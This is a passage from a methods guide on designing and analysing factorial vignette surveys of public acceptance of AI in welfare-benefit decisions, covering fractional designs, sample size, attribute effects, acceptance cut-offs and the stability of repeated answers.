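A design's resolution describes how much it mixes effects together. At resolution III, some attribute effects are mixed with interactions between two attributes. At resolution IV, attribute effects are separate from these interactions, but some of the interactions are mixed with one another. The eight benefits vignettes have this resolution. At resolution V, all attribute effects and all interactions between two attributes are separate. Kleinewiese recommends resolution V for social science wherever practicable. She also advises researchers to check the designs their software produces. When she used a popular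 program to build resolution IV designs for eight attributes, some attribute effects were mixed with interactions, so the designs were actually resolution III.

Adding an attribute does not always require more vignettes. If the benefits researcher adds accuracy as a fifth two-level attribute and sets it to the product of the other four, the resulting resolution V design has sixteen vignettes, the same number as the full set for four attributes.

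### Two designs from 2026

The AI-disclosure study varied four features of the writing process, each either high or low: whether the writer could have done without AI, how much effort the writer made, how deliberately the writer steered the AI, and how directly the AI's text went into the final version. It used a resolution IV half fraction, meaning eight of the sixteen possible combinations. Crossing these eight with the respondent's imagined role (reader or writer) and six kinds of text gave 96 vignettes. Each respondent saw one and answered yes or no.

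They said they used half the combinations because this would require fewer participants. They added that the effects of single attributes might be mixed with interactions, but that this was not a problem because they did not analyse interactions among the four features. Such mixing with two-way interactions occurs in a resolution III design, yet they also write that theirs was resolution IV, which keeps attribute effects separate from two-way interactions. If the design was actually resolution III, ignoring the interactions would not have helped, because a real interaction would have been counted as part of an attribute's effect.

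The benefit of using only half the vignettes is also doubtful. An attribute's effect is estimated by comparing everyone who saw one level with everyone who saw the other, so its precision depends on the total number of answers and hardly at all on the number of different vignettes. Using half did raise the number of people per vignette from about four to between seven and eight. Kleinewiese advises having at least five, so that no vignette's result depends on one person's peculiarities.

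In one striking interaction, readers thought disclosure less necessary when the writer had deliberately steered the AI, while writers leaned towards thinking it more necessary. The researchers could detect this because they presented all eight combinations from both the reader's and the writer's perspective. If perspective had been one of the four attributes in the half fraction, they could not have distinguished this interaction from another one.

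Chow and colleagues kept all 36 of their vignettes and showed each person ten, eight with AI and two without. They used a preset schedule so that each of the 32 AI vignettes would appear about equally often. This design let them study how the effect of AI varied by task. On a five-point scale, using AI lowered people's intention to ask a colleague for help by 0.24 points on average. The drop was 0.41 points for brainstorming. For looking up information, it was only 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

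The workplace study is the better model for the benefits survey. The researcher can give half the respondents the eight vignettes in the table and the other half the eight that would otherwise be discarded. Each respondent still judges eight vignettes, but the survey covers all sixteen.

### Assigning decks and avoiding fatigue

How the researcher divides the vignettes into decks matters because people may judge a vignette by comparison with the others in their deck. Steiner and colleagues call this a set effect. If one deck contained only decisions by AI alone and the other only human decisions, the researcher could not separate the effect of who decides from the difference between the decks. A respondent who saw only AI decisions might also start to accept the mildest of them. The split based on the table avoids this, since both decks contain every level four times. Only the interaction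 among all four attributes cannot be separated from the difference between decks, and few researchers would need to estimate it. Lang stresses that the researcher should then assign the decks to respondents at random.

Researchers occasionally have good reason to keep one attribute constant within a deck. Steiner and colleagues showed each respondent only men or only women. Few people would openly say that a woman should earn less than a man for the same job, and with this design respondents could not guess that the researchers were comparing the two sexes. A survey on whether AI may treat citizens and foreigners differently might need the same precaution.

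There is no agreed maximum deck size. Steiner and colleagues used nine vignettes, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned six pairs plus a repeat of the first. In the workplace study, people took a median of 37 seconds per vignette, or about six minutes for ten. Their stated intention to seek help fell by 0.009 points with each further vignette, which would add up to less than a tenth of a point by the tenth. The researchers suspected fatigue, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

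This is reassuring about ten vignettes but not about thirty. An average can also miss fatigue, because tired people may answer more carelessly without giving lower answers. Careless answers shrink attribute effects, so a better check is whether the effects are smaller in the second half of the deck than in the first. The benefits vignettes are short and have one question each, so eight should be manageable.

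### How many respondents

Suppose the researcher wants to be able to detect an attribute effect of 5 percentage points, say 47.5 against 52.5 percent acceptance. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which gives the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula. The number of answers needed for each level is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.475 × 0.525 + 0.525 × 0.475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,564

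or about 3,130 answers for the two levels together. If each person judges one vignette, that means 3,130 people. With eight vignettes each, it seems to take only 391.

But eight answers from one person give less information than eight answers from different people, because someone who accepts one use of AI is more likely to accept the next. The usual correction multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the survey needs about 7,500 answers from 940 people.

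For this kind of design, the correction is often too strict. Each respondent sees both levels of every attribute equally often, so a person who says yes to almost everything raises both acceptance shares without changing the difference between them. If general leniency were the only reason for the correlation, about 313 people would be enough. But people may also disagree about the attribute itself. In the extreme case, where some always insist on a human and others always insist on AI, a person's eight answers contain no more information about the effect than one comparison would, and the study again needs roughly 3,130 people. Without a pilot, 940 people is a reasonable number to plan for.

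Simulation is better when pilot data are available. Chow and colleagues estimated the noise from their pilot data, simulated their study 1,000 times, and found that 200 participants would give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers who care about interactions should simulate those too. Detecting that a human decision matters 5 points more for housing support than for small payments takes about four times as many answers as detecting a 5-point effect of a single attribute, because the interaction compares two differences, each estimated from only half the data.

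The budget often determines the sample size. Bogiatzis-Gibbons had £6,000, enough for 2,211 people making six choices each, and calculated that this sample could detect effects as small as 3 points, or 3.9 after allowing for people who answer differently when asked the same question twice. Detecting effects of 2 points would have taken 4,904 people, even without that allowance.

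## Turning yes-no answers into attribute weights and norms

Suppose 940 people take the planned benefits survey. Each answers yes or no to the eight vignettes in one of two decks, which together cover all sixteen. This produces 7,520 answers, half about AI deciding alone and half about a human advised by AI. To report a norm from them, the researcher has to work out how much each attribute matters and then decide how much acceptance is enough. The choices made in either step can reverse the conclusion.

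### Marginal means and attribute effects

The marginal mean of a level is the share of yes answers across all vignettes with that level. In the invented results, respondents said yes 2,331 times out of 3,760 when a human decided and 1,504 times out of 3,760 when AI decided alone, so the marginal means are 62 and 40 percent.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, give general formulas for paired choices, which are easy to adapt to single vignettes. Let Y(i, d, x) be 1 if respondent i would accept the vignette with decision-maker d and combination x of the other three attributes, and 0 if not. There are eight such combinations. Then:

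M(d) = average of Y(i, d, x) over all respondents i and all eight combinations x

Attribute effect = M(human) − M(AI alone) = 62% − 40% = 22 percentage points

Averaging the differences within the eight matched pairs, in line with the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), gives the same 22 points.

Nobody judged all sixteen vignettes, so half the values of Y are missing. Random assignment still lets us estimate averages, but it does not recover any one person's missing answers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that such experiments generally estimate features of a group, not of specific individuals. Using the averages also means assuming that recorded answers match people's real preferences, though Clayton and colleagues offer a correction for answers that do not.

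A report should include the marginal means as well as the effect. A rise from 70 to 92 percent is also 22 points, but in that case a large majority would accept AI alone.

Most researchers get these numbers from a regression. In their hiring study, Wang and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to predict each choice from the levels shown. They clustered the standard errors by respondent because one person's answers are likely to resemble each other. In a balanced design like the benefits survey, the regression coefficient for a human decision equals the 22-point difference.

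### Estimating an interaction

The effect of a human decision may depend on what is at stake. To find out, the researcher calculates it separately for each kind of payment:

| | AI alone | A human advised by AI | Effect of a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-off payment | 54% | 66% | 12 points |
| Monthly housing support | 26% | 58% | 32 points |
| Average | 40% | 62% | 22 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 32 − 12 = 20 points. A regression gives the same answer if the researcher adds the product of the two attributes. With "human" and "housing" each equal to 1 when the vignette has that level and 0 otherwise, the equation is:

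Acceptance share = 54 + 12 × human − 28 × housing + 20 × human × housing

The coefficient of 12 is the effect of a human decision for small payments only, because the researcher coded small payments as 0, making them the reference level. People often misread such a coefficient as the overall effect. If the researcher had coded housing support as 0 instead, the coefficient would be 32.

With three or more levels, the choice of reference level also changes how large the interactions look, as Wang and colleagues note in their own analysis. Suppose the survey also covered disability pensions, where a human decision adds 35 points. With small payments as the reference level, the interactions are 20 points for housing support and 23 for pensions. With housing support as the reference level, the interaction for pensions is only 3 points, and a researcher who reported only that number would suggest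 that stakes hardly matter. Reporting the effect at every level, here 12, 32 and 35 points, is safer.

### What a multilevel logistic model adds

So far, the calculations treat the public as a single body. A multilevel logistic model also describes how individuals differ. In simplified form, it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ) × human + terms for the other attributes

Here p is the probability that respondent i says yes, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a yes. The number a sets the general level of acceptance, and uᵢ is how much more lenient respondent i is than average. The coefficient b is the average weight people give to a human decision, and vᵢ is how much respondent i's weight differs from that average. The equation is based on the idea that people say yes when their support for a system passes some threshold.

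The most useful addition is the spread of vᵢ, because it measures disagreement about the attribute. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) analyses a conjoint experiment on incentive schemes with a closely related model, the mixed logit. It lets the weights of most attributes vary between people along a bell curve and estimates the standard deviation of each. The standard deviations for financial and charitable incentives, among other attributes, were clearly above zero, which showed that respondents disagreed about them.

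In the benefits survey, the average weight of a human decision might be 1.2, with a standard deviation of 2. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 27 percent of people have a weight below zero, meaning that a human decision makes them less likely to say yes. The 22-point effect does not show that some people respond this way.

The bell curve is an assumption, however, and it can be badly wrong when a public is polarised, because it puts most people near the middle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered two yes-no questions about snacks ten times each. Most were perfectly consistent. Nine of the consistent participants ranked fruit snacks above a 3 Musketeers bar and the bar above M&M's, while six had the reverse ranking. A bell curve fitted to these fifteen people would imply that many of them had hardly any preference, though none of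 them did.

The ratio of two model weights can also serve as an exchange rate between attributes. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* divides each attribute's weight by the weight of money to estimate how much people would pay for that attribute. If the benefits survey included error rates, and each additional wrongful rejection per 100 applicants had a weight of −0.08, the average weights would imply that people would accept 1.2 / 0.08 = 15 more wrongful rejections per 100 applicants to have a human decide. Wang and colleagues point out that subtracting one attribute effect from another does not give such a rate.

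Logistic models express effects in log-odds, which are hard to interpret. The change in log-odds that raises an acceptance share from 40 to 62 percent would raise one of 90 percent only to about 96. The scale can also make an interaction appear where there is none in percentage points. If a human decision raises acceptance from 50 to 60 percent for one payment and from 85 to 95 percent for another, both effects are 10 points, but the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 for the first and about 3.4 for the second. For a policy report, the researcher should convert the model's results back into acceptance shares.

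### Averages and majorities

A positive attribute effect does not mean that most people favour the attribute. Consider another invented public and the eight matched pairs of vignettes that differ only in who decides:

| Share of the public | What a human decision does to their answers | Contribution to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Turns no into yes in all eight pairs | +20 points |
| 60% | Turns yes into no in one pair | −7.5 points |
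| 20% | Changes nothing | 0 |

The effect is 20 − 60/8 = +12.5 points. It is positive even though three times as many people react against human oversight as for it, because the smaller group changes its answers eight times as often.

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this argument about elections in a paper published in 2022. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, a set of slides discussing an earlier version, reproduces their example of five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each party. From best to worst, the voters rank the candidates as follows:

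| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Republican man, Republican woman, Democratic man, Democratic woman |
| 4 and 5 | Democratic woman, Republican woman, Democratic man, Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party than gender. The other two prefer women and care more about gender than party. If every candidate faces each of the other three, men win four of the six comparisons and women win two for each of voters 1 to 3. For each of voters 4 and 5, men win one and women win five. Altogether, men win 14 of 30 comparisons and women win 16, so the effect of being a man is −2/30, or about −7 percentage points.

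Abramson and colleagues conclude that the attribute effect mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, and does not reflect what the majority prefers. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the effect is still the average change in a candidate's share of the vote, which is what many people who study elections want to know. Intensity belongs in that calculation. Nearly everyone might prefer a benefits letter in a more readable typeface, but few would choose one system over another because of it. A count of people who prefer the typeface would make it look very important, whereas its attribute effect would be close to zero.

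Imai thinks both sides' claims are true. He says they disagree only about which quantity is more useful, which depends on the application, and that the disagreement disappears if there are no interactions.

The benefits office can use the effect of 12.5 points to claim that a human decision raises the average acceptance share, but not that most people want a human to decide. The effect is also a poor guide to what the office should permit. Suppose the 60 percent accept only one of the sixteen vignettes, in which AI alone decides on a small payment with an explanation and an appeal, because they think an official would just cause delay. Suppose also that the 20 percent whose answers never change accept everything. In seven of the eight pairs, a human decision then raises acceptance from 20 to 40 percent. In the remaining pair, it lowers acceptance from 80 to 40 percent. If the office put a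 human in charge everywhere because the average effect is positive, it would abolish the only arrangement that a majority accepts.

To count how many people react for and against oversight, the researcher needs the same person to answer both vignettes in a matched pair. The two decks of eight recommended for estimating effects don't allow this, because any two vignettes in the same deck differ on at least two attributes. A good compromise is to give all sixteen vignettes to a random subsample and one of the shorter decks to everyone else.

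### Reweighting to realistic cases

The 22-point effect gives small payments and housing support equal weight because the researcher showed them equally often. The average effect across the office's caseload depends on its mix of decisions, even if people's opinions stay the same. It is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 32 = 14 points if small payments make up 90 percent of decisions, and 30 points if housing support does.

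In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2022), de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai show that this can change a study's conclusion. They found that 88 percent of the conjoint studies in major political science journals from 2014 to 2018 showed all levels equally often. In a later study, Ono and Burden asked 1,583 people to choose between invented candidates with thirteen attributes. Being a woman seemed to make no difference to candidates for Congress, with an effect of −0.09 points. But two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues checked.

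When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the candidates realistic combinations of attributes, being a woman lowered a Republican's support by 1.98 points and raised a Democrat's by 5.69. The party label accounted for less than a fifth of the change for Democrats. Most of it came from other attributes that differ between real and invented candidates, such as their position on military spending. For presidential candidates, the realistic combinations made little difference because gender hardly interacted with anything else.

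The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. De la Cuesta and colleagues obtained them by fitting a model to the original answers and simulating new experiments from it. When they instead reweighted the original results for presidential and congressional candidates together, the estimates had the same signs, but the margins of error included zero for both parties.

Researchers can weight the cases before or after the survey. To do it before, they can show each vignette as often as the corresponding case occurs. If they care mainly about who decides, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend showing "AI alone" and "a human advised by AI" equally often and drawing the other attributes at realistic rates. Ideally, the office knows how often each combination of attributes occurs. If it knows only how common each level is, researchers can draw the attributes independently, which gives the right effect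 as long as no three attributes interact. They can test for such interactions.

After the survey, the researcher can weight each answer by how common the case is in reality divided by how common it was in the survey. Small payments make up 90 percent of the caseload but 50 percent of the vignettes, so their weight is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The weight for housing support is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. This costs precision. A standard formula for the effective number of answers is:

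(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 answers split equally between the two payments, this comes to about 610, so the survey loses almost 40 percent of its information.

Researchers cannot always tell which cases should count as realistic. Housing decisions may be a tenth of the caseload but cause most of the harm from wrong decisions. Weighting by present practice can also defeat the purpose of the survey. If the office allows no appeals, vignettes with an appeal would get a weight of zero, even though the government may be considering introducing them. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest trying several distributions when no natural one exists. The researcher should also publish the separate effects of 12 and 32 points, so that readers can apply their own weights.

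### Choosing a cut-off

A researcher needs a cut-off for acceptance to say which arrangements the public permits. An early project on privacy shows how much the results depend on that cut-off. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) wanted to turn people's views about privacy into rules that software could enforce. They relied on contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of the co-authors, which holds that sharing information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting. For example, patients expect to tell their doctors about their health, but don't expect to hear about their doctors' health.

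A norm of this kind specifies who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what type of information it is and under what condition the sender may share it. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues wrote questions about universities by crossing these features, much as in a factorial survey. One question was whether it is acceptable for a professor to share a student's attendance record with the department chair if the student is performing poorly.

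There were about 28,000 possible combinations. The researchers removed those that made no sense or fell outside the common cases, then divided the remaining 1,411 questions into 15 sets. They recruited 451 Americans aged 18 to 26 who were students or recent graduates. Each person answered one set of 88 or 89 questions, so every question got about 30 answers. Respondents could answer yes or no, or say that the question did not make sense.

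A norm's approval score was the share of answers that were yes. *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms*, Yan Shvartzshnaider's blog post about the project, gives an example from each extreme. Respondents strongly approved of a professor sending a student's attendance record to a graduate school with the student's permission. They strongly opposed a teaching assistant telling classmates the grades of a student who was performing poorly.

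Most questions were less clear-cut. The table shows how many had enough yeses or enough noes to pass two different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Enough yeses | Enough noes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 315 | 645 | 451 |
| At least 66% | 115 | 300 | 996 |

Raising the cut-off from 50 to 66 percent eliminates 200 of the 315 approved norms, even though the answers are the same. If a question gets 18 yeses, 8 noes and 4 answers that it makes no sense, its approval score is 18/30, or 60 percent. Software with a 50 percent cut-off would then allow the professor to share the record, and software with a 66 percent cut-off would block it. If the researchers had left out the 4 people who found the question senseless, the score would have been 18/26, or 69 percent, and the norm would have passed both cut-offs. Because there are only 30 answers, the true approval rate behind the 60 percent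 score could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 75 percent.

In the published version of the paper, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues wrote that they had discovered norms with "strong majoritarian consensus among users". That description is fair for the 115 norms that passed the higher cut-off, but nearly a third of the questions had no majority either way. When the researchers later checked their rules for contradictions, they treated all 1,096 norms that failed the 50 percent cut-off as disapproved. A majority had said no to only 645 of them, so they counted the rest as forbidden when those only lacked majority approval.

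Shvartzshnaider and colleagues counted how often each respondent's answers differed from the resulting rules, and found the least disagreement with approval cut-offs between 40 and 60 percent. Following the majority on every question always produces the least disagreement, whatever the survey is about, so we learn nothing specific about privacy or their respondents from this result. If 60 percent of people approve of something, for example, permitting it goes against the answers of 40 percent, while blocking it goes against the answers of 60 percent.

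A higher cut-off makes sense if permitting a use someone objects to is worse than blocking a use someone accepts. If it is w times as bad, the government should permit the use only if the acceptance share is above w / (1 + w). If the mistakes are equally bad, w is 1 and the cut-off is 50 percent. With a cut-off of two-thirds, one person's objection counts twice as much as another's approval, and with a cut-off of 90 percent it counts nine times as much. A wrong decision about housing support can leave a family homeless, so a higher cut-off seems reasonable there than for a small payment. The researcher should choose and explain the cut-offs before seeing the results, because it is easy to find one afterwards that gives a convenient answer.

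### Groups that disagree

An overall acceptance share can pass the cut-off even when the people most affected are mostly opposed. If benefit claimants are a tenth of the public, and 30 percent of them accept a system while 70 percent of everyone else does, the overall share is 66 percent. The government could require acceptance to pass the cut-off in each affected group, or at least publish each group's share.

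Comparing attribute effects is not enough to reveal such disagreement because, as *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2019) explains, an attribute effect measures support relative to a baseline. Suppose having a human decide raises acceptance from 20 to 40 percent among claimants and from 60 to 80 percent among everyone else. The effect is 20 points in both groups, but the marginal means show that most claimants reject both systems and most other people accept both.

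Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used marginal means to compare views on AI regulation in seven countries. In late 2025, they asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of regulatory proposals. In the pooled results, respondents favoured government regulation over self-regulation by technology companies and international rules over national ones. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between the two. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Reporting the pooled results as a shared norm would have misrepresented opinion in several countries.

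Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also shows why it is a mistake to apply a 50 percent cut-off to paired choices. Respondents chose proposals that prioritised safety roughly 56 percent of the time and those that prioritised innovation roughly 44 percent, a difference of 12 points. They also rated each proposal on a seven-point scale, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint on average, so the 44 percent does not mean that most people rejected regulation aimed at innovation.

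### Rules with conditions

Researchers should apply the cut-off to whole vignettes, not to single attribute levels. In the survey with the 22-point effect, AI alone has a marginal mean of 40 percent, so it fails a 50 percent cut-off, but it passes for small payments, where its acceptance share is 54 percent. A conditional rule summarizes this better, letting AI alone decide on small payments but requiring a human to decide on housing support.

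The rule may need further conditions, because the 54 percent averages over vignettes with and without an explanation or an appeal. If the share is 64 percent with an appeal and 44 percent without one, AI alone may decide on small payments only if applicants can appeal to a person. Each added condition is based on fewer answers. In this survey, 470 people judge each vignette, which gives a margin of error of about 4.5 points. A vignette with 52 percent acceptance could therefore fall on either side of the cut-off, so the researcher should call it contested.

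Under the much stricter 66 percent rule, only a human decision on small payments passes on average, and neither arrangement passes for housing support. No vignette described officials deciding about housing without AI, so these results don't show that people want that. They might like it even less if it meant long delays. A survey that might lead a government to reject AI should include the arrangement that would replace it.

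Conditional rules can also conflict when people combine them. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues wrote their approved norms in a formal logic and checked them for conflicts with an automatic theorem prover. With the 50 percent cut-off, 138 of the 1,096 disapproved norms were possible under the approved ones. For instance, respondents allowed professors to share a student's test result with a teaching assistant but not with other students, although a teaching assistant may also be a student.

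With the 66 percent cut-off, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues found 59 cases in which respondents approved of information being passed on in two steps but not directly. In one, respondents approved of a teaching assistant telling a professor about a struggling student's attendance, and of the professor telling the department chair, but only 17 percent thought the assistant should tell the chair directly. The researchers saw this pattern as a possible sign that the rules did not match what people expected. It may also be sensible, if people trust the professor to decide what the chair needs to know.

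The same could happen in the benefits office. People might accept AI flagging suspicious claims and an official suspending payments on flagged claims, but refuse to let AI suspend payments itself. If the official approves every flag without looking, AI is in effect suspending payments, even though each step follows a rule people accepted. The researcher can check for this by describing the whole process in one vignette and varying how carefully the official reviews each flag.

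## Repeating questions to test whether answers are stable

The calculations so far have treated every recorded yes as the respondent's real preference. Researchers can check this by asking the same person the same question twice. If many people change their answer although nothing relevant has changed, either some recorded answers are wrong or some respondents had no settled preference.

### How the test works

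Clayton and colleagues recommend repeating the first task at the end of the survey. Their respondents chose one option from each of five pairs, then saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. Repeat agreement, the share who choose the same option both times, is 100 percent if everyone is consistent and about 50 percent if everyone chooses at random.

According to Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the test is informative only if nothing relevant happens between the two questions, respondents don't remember the first one, and the people who drop out are as consistent as those who stay. A gap of several weeks helps people forget, but it also gives them time to learn something new or leave the study. Repeating the question within one survey avoids both problems, provided people don't notice the repetition. In the thirteen surveys that Clayton and colleagues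 ran, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing it, even when asked to explain their choices carefully.

The benefits vignettes are shorter than most paired choices, so respondents might remember them better. But the vignettes in between would use the same few phrases in other combinations, which should make any single vignette hard to recall. Jenke and King also repeated ordinary survey questions within one survey, with similar questions in between, and again nobody reported seeing the same question twice.

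### Unsteady answers, steady averages

Clayton and colleagues used the test in reruns of eight published political science studies, on subjects such as immigration, climate agreements and housing developments. They recruited 3,289 new respondents, each of whom took part in two of the studies. After they removed people who failed an attention check, repeat agreement ranged from 73 to 81 percent and averaged 77, about halfway between the 50 percent expected from random answers and perfect consistency.

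The attribute effects, however, were much the same as before. Clayton and colleagues compared all 170 with the originals and found a median correlation within a study of 0.9. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, switches in both directions largely cancel out, leaving a smaller version of the real difference. A successful replication therefore does not show that the effects are the right size. If the new respondents switch as often as the original ones did, both surveys will understate the effects by the same proportion.

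Jenke and King found almost the same rate of switching in 53 surveys over three years, in which 23 percent of respondents on average changed their answer to a repeated question. The two projects share an author, Gary King, and a similar design, so their results are not entirely independent. Jenke and King also reexamined a 1948 study of voters in Elmira who reported their choice of candidate twice, a month apart. Between 11 and 33 percent changed their choice, depending on what one assumes about those who dropped out.

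People answer simpler questions more consistently. Clayton and colleagues asked one group to choose between invented candidates and to state directly which party and policies they preferred, then asked the same questions about a week later. Answers matched 79.5 percent of the time for the candidate choices and between 86.7 and 97.4 percent for the direct questions. Consistency for yes-no judgements of one benefits vignette probably falls somewhere in between, since the vignette involves several attributes but only one description.

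The 79.5 percent agreement after a week was no lower than the agreement in the eight replications, where only minutes passed between the two questions. Most of the switching therefore does not seem to come from people changing their minds over the week.

### The switching-error formula

Suppose that everyone has a definite preference about every vignette, but that the recorded answer is the opposite of it with probability τ (the Greek letter tau). This probability is the switching error. A respondent gives the same answer twice if both answers are right or both are wrong. If errors in the two answers are independent, then:

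repeat agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving this for τ gives:

τ = (1 − √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

With 77 percent agreement, the error rate τ is (1 − √0.54)/2, or about 0.13. So about 13 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, although 23 percent of people changed theirs. The second figure is higher because each person has two chances to make an error.

These errors pull every acceptance share towards 50 percent. If the true share is A, the recorded share consists of the people who would accept the vignette and answer correctly, plus those who would reject it and answer wrongly:

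recorded share = A(1 − τ) + (1 − A)τ = A(1 − 2τ) + τ

When the researcher subtracts one such share from another, the τ at the end cancels out, so the recorded attribute effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ. To correct it, the researcher divides by 1 − 2τ. In the benefits survey, a human decision raised acceptance by 22 points, so if repeat agreement is 77 percent, the corrected effect is 22 / 0.735, or about 30 points. The size of the correction depends heavily on the agreement:

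| Repeat agreement | Switching error | A recorded 22-point effect becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 23 points |
| 90% | 5% | 25 points |
| 77% | 13% | 30 points |
| 70% | 18% | 35 points |
| 60% | 28% | 49 points |

The correction moves the acceptance shares away from 50 percent. The share for a human decision rises from 62 to 66 percent, and the share for AI alone falls from 40 to 36 percent. Since the correction never moves a share across 50 percent, it cannot change which arrangements have majority support. It can change whether a share meets a higher cut-off, such as 66 percent. The share for a human decision is below that cut-off before the correction and just above it afterwards, at 66.3 percent.

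The correction does not change which attribute matters most either, because it divides every effect by the same number. It can change comparisons between groups, because some groups answer more consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower agreement among younger, non-white and male respondents. Suppose the recorded effect is 22 points among both younger and older people, but agreement is 70 percent among the younger and 85 percent among the older. The corrected effects are 35 and 26 points, so the two groups differ even though their recorded effects were the same.

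Such corrections can also reverse a finding. In a study by Arias and Blair, Republicans seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners. After Clayton and colleagues corrected each group's answers separately, Democrats were more opposed. Across the eight studies, about 82 percent of the between-group differences in attribute effects grew after correction, 12 percent shrank and 5 percent reversed.

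None of this removes acquiescence, because people who say yes to everything repeat their answers perfectly.

### Do people have a preference to begin with?

The correction assumes that a steady preference lies behind each unsteady answer. Political scientists have debated this assumption since 1964, when Philip Converse proposed that many people have no real opinion on major political issues. As Zaller and Feldman describe his view in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), these people politely pick one of the options the interviewer offers, almost at random.

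If Converse is right, the correction can be badly misleading. In the earlier example of 20 firm supporters of human decisions and 80 coin-tossers, 60 percent gave the same answer both times. At that rate of agreement, the formula raises the recorded effect from 20 points to 45 and support for the human-led system from 60 to 72 percent. But only the 20 firm supporters have a preference. The formula assumes that the coin-tossers also have preferences, which the survey failed to record, and so it counts preferences that don't exist.

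Converse's critics replied that most people have stable attitudes, which vague survey questions measure badly. This view fits the correction best. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested it with Americans who stated their positions on four economic issues in 1972 and again in 1976. They averaged each person's four answers, which should cancel out much of the random error. Among people who correctly identified the more left-wing presidential candidate on all four issues, the correlation between their averages in the two years was 0.88. Among those who got all four wrong, it was 0.36.

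Freeder and colleagues conclude that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. People can change their minds for good reasons over four years, so these results are weak evidence about switching within a single survey. But they give a reason to doubt that everyone has a fixed preference about benefits decisions. The people with stable views mostly knew and agreed with their party's position, and few parties have a well-known position on who should approve a housing claim.

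Zaller and Feldman offer a third explanation. They argue that most people have conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, and answer from whichever ones come to mind at that moment. They describe a teacher who wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. In the benefits survey, a respondent might sincerely give opposite answers if they think first of a cold-hearted official and later of a computer error that leaves a family without rent.

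To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman interviewed people twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the respondents explained each answer just after giving it. Among those whose reasons were evenly balanced over the two interviews, 50 to 59 percent gave the same answer both times, compared with 87 to 96 percent of those whose reasons all supported the same side.

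This support is weaker than it looks because it is partly circular. Someone who switches sides and has to explain each answer will naturally give reasons for both. This is less of a problem for the other half of the respondents, who before answering said what came to mind, and they showed a similar but weaker pattern. Reasons from a single interview hardly predicted who would switch. Zaller and Feldman infer that people are often unaware of their conflicting views while they answer. If so, asking respondents whether they feel torn will not identify most of those who will switch.

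Jenke and King argue that some randomness is inherent in how people make decisions, and that neither missing opinions nor bad questions are the main reason people switch answers when a question is repeated. In four experiments, they improved the wording of questions from a major American election survey, and people switched about as often as before. They also put the same lead-in question just before both the original and the repeat, so that the same ideas would be fresh in people's minds each time, but this made hardly any difference either.

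Jenke and King's most direct evidence comes from eight experiments in which they told respondents how likely each candidate was to be the better one. In the first, respondents voted for four separate offices, knowing only that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. Someone who just wants the best chance of a good result should choose A every time, but 45 percent did not. Over the eight experiments, about half of respondents departed from this kind of consistent rule. Jenke and King think many people choose an option about as often as they believe it is the right one, a habit psychologists call probability matching.

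These experiments don't quite show that the choices were random. A person who votes for A three times and B once may be deliberately spreading the risk, and might do the same the next day. In one experiment, respondents divided ten votes between two candidates, and a split of seven to three could also be deliberate. The experiments on timing are more convincing. People who spent about two seconds on a question were no more consistent than if they had tossed a coin. Switching fell as people took longer, but levelled off at about 22 percent after ten seconds, so haste explains only some of it.

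The theories overlap more than the dispute suggests, since Jenke and King accept that some of the randomness may come from whichever considerations happen to come to mind. For the benefits survey, the more important difference is how the researcher should treat the 22 points. If people have firm preferences and occasionally slip, the corrected 30 points is the better estimate. If a respondent has mixed feelings and would say yes on eight days out of ten, a no on one of the other two days is not an error, and the uncorrected share is a fair estimate of the share of the public that would say yes on a given day. A report should give both figures, together with the repeat agreement.

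### Many repeats of the same moral question

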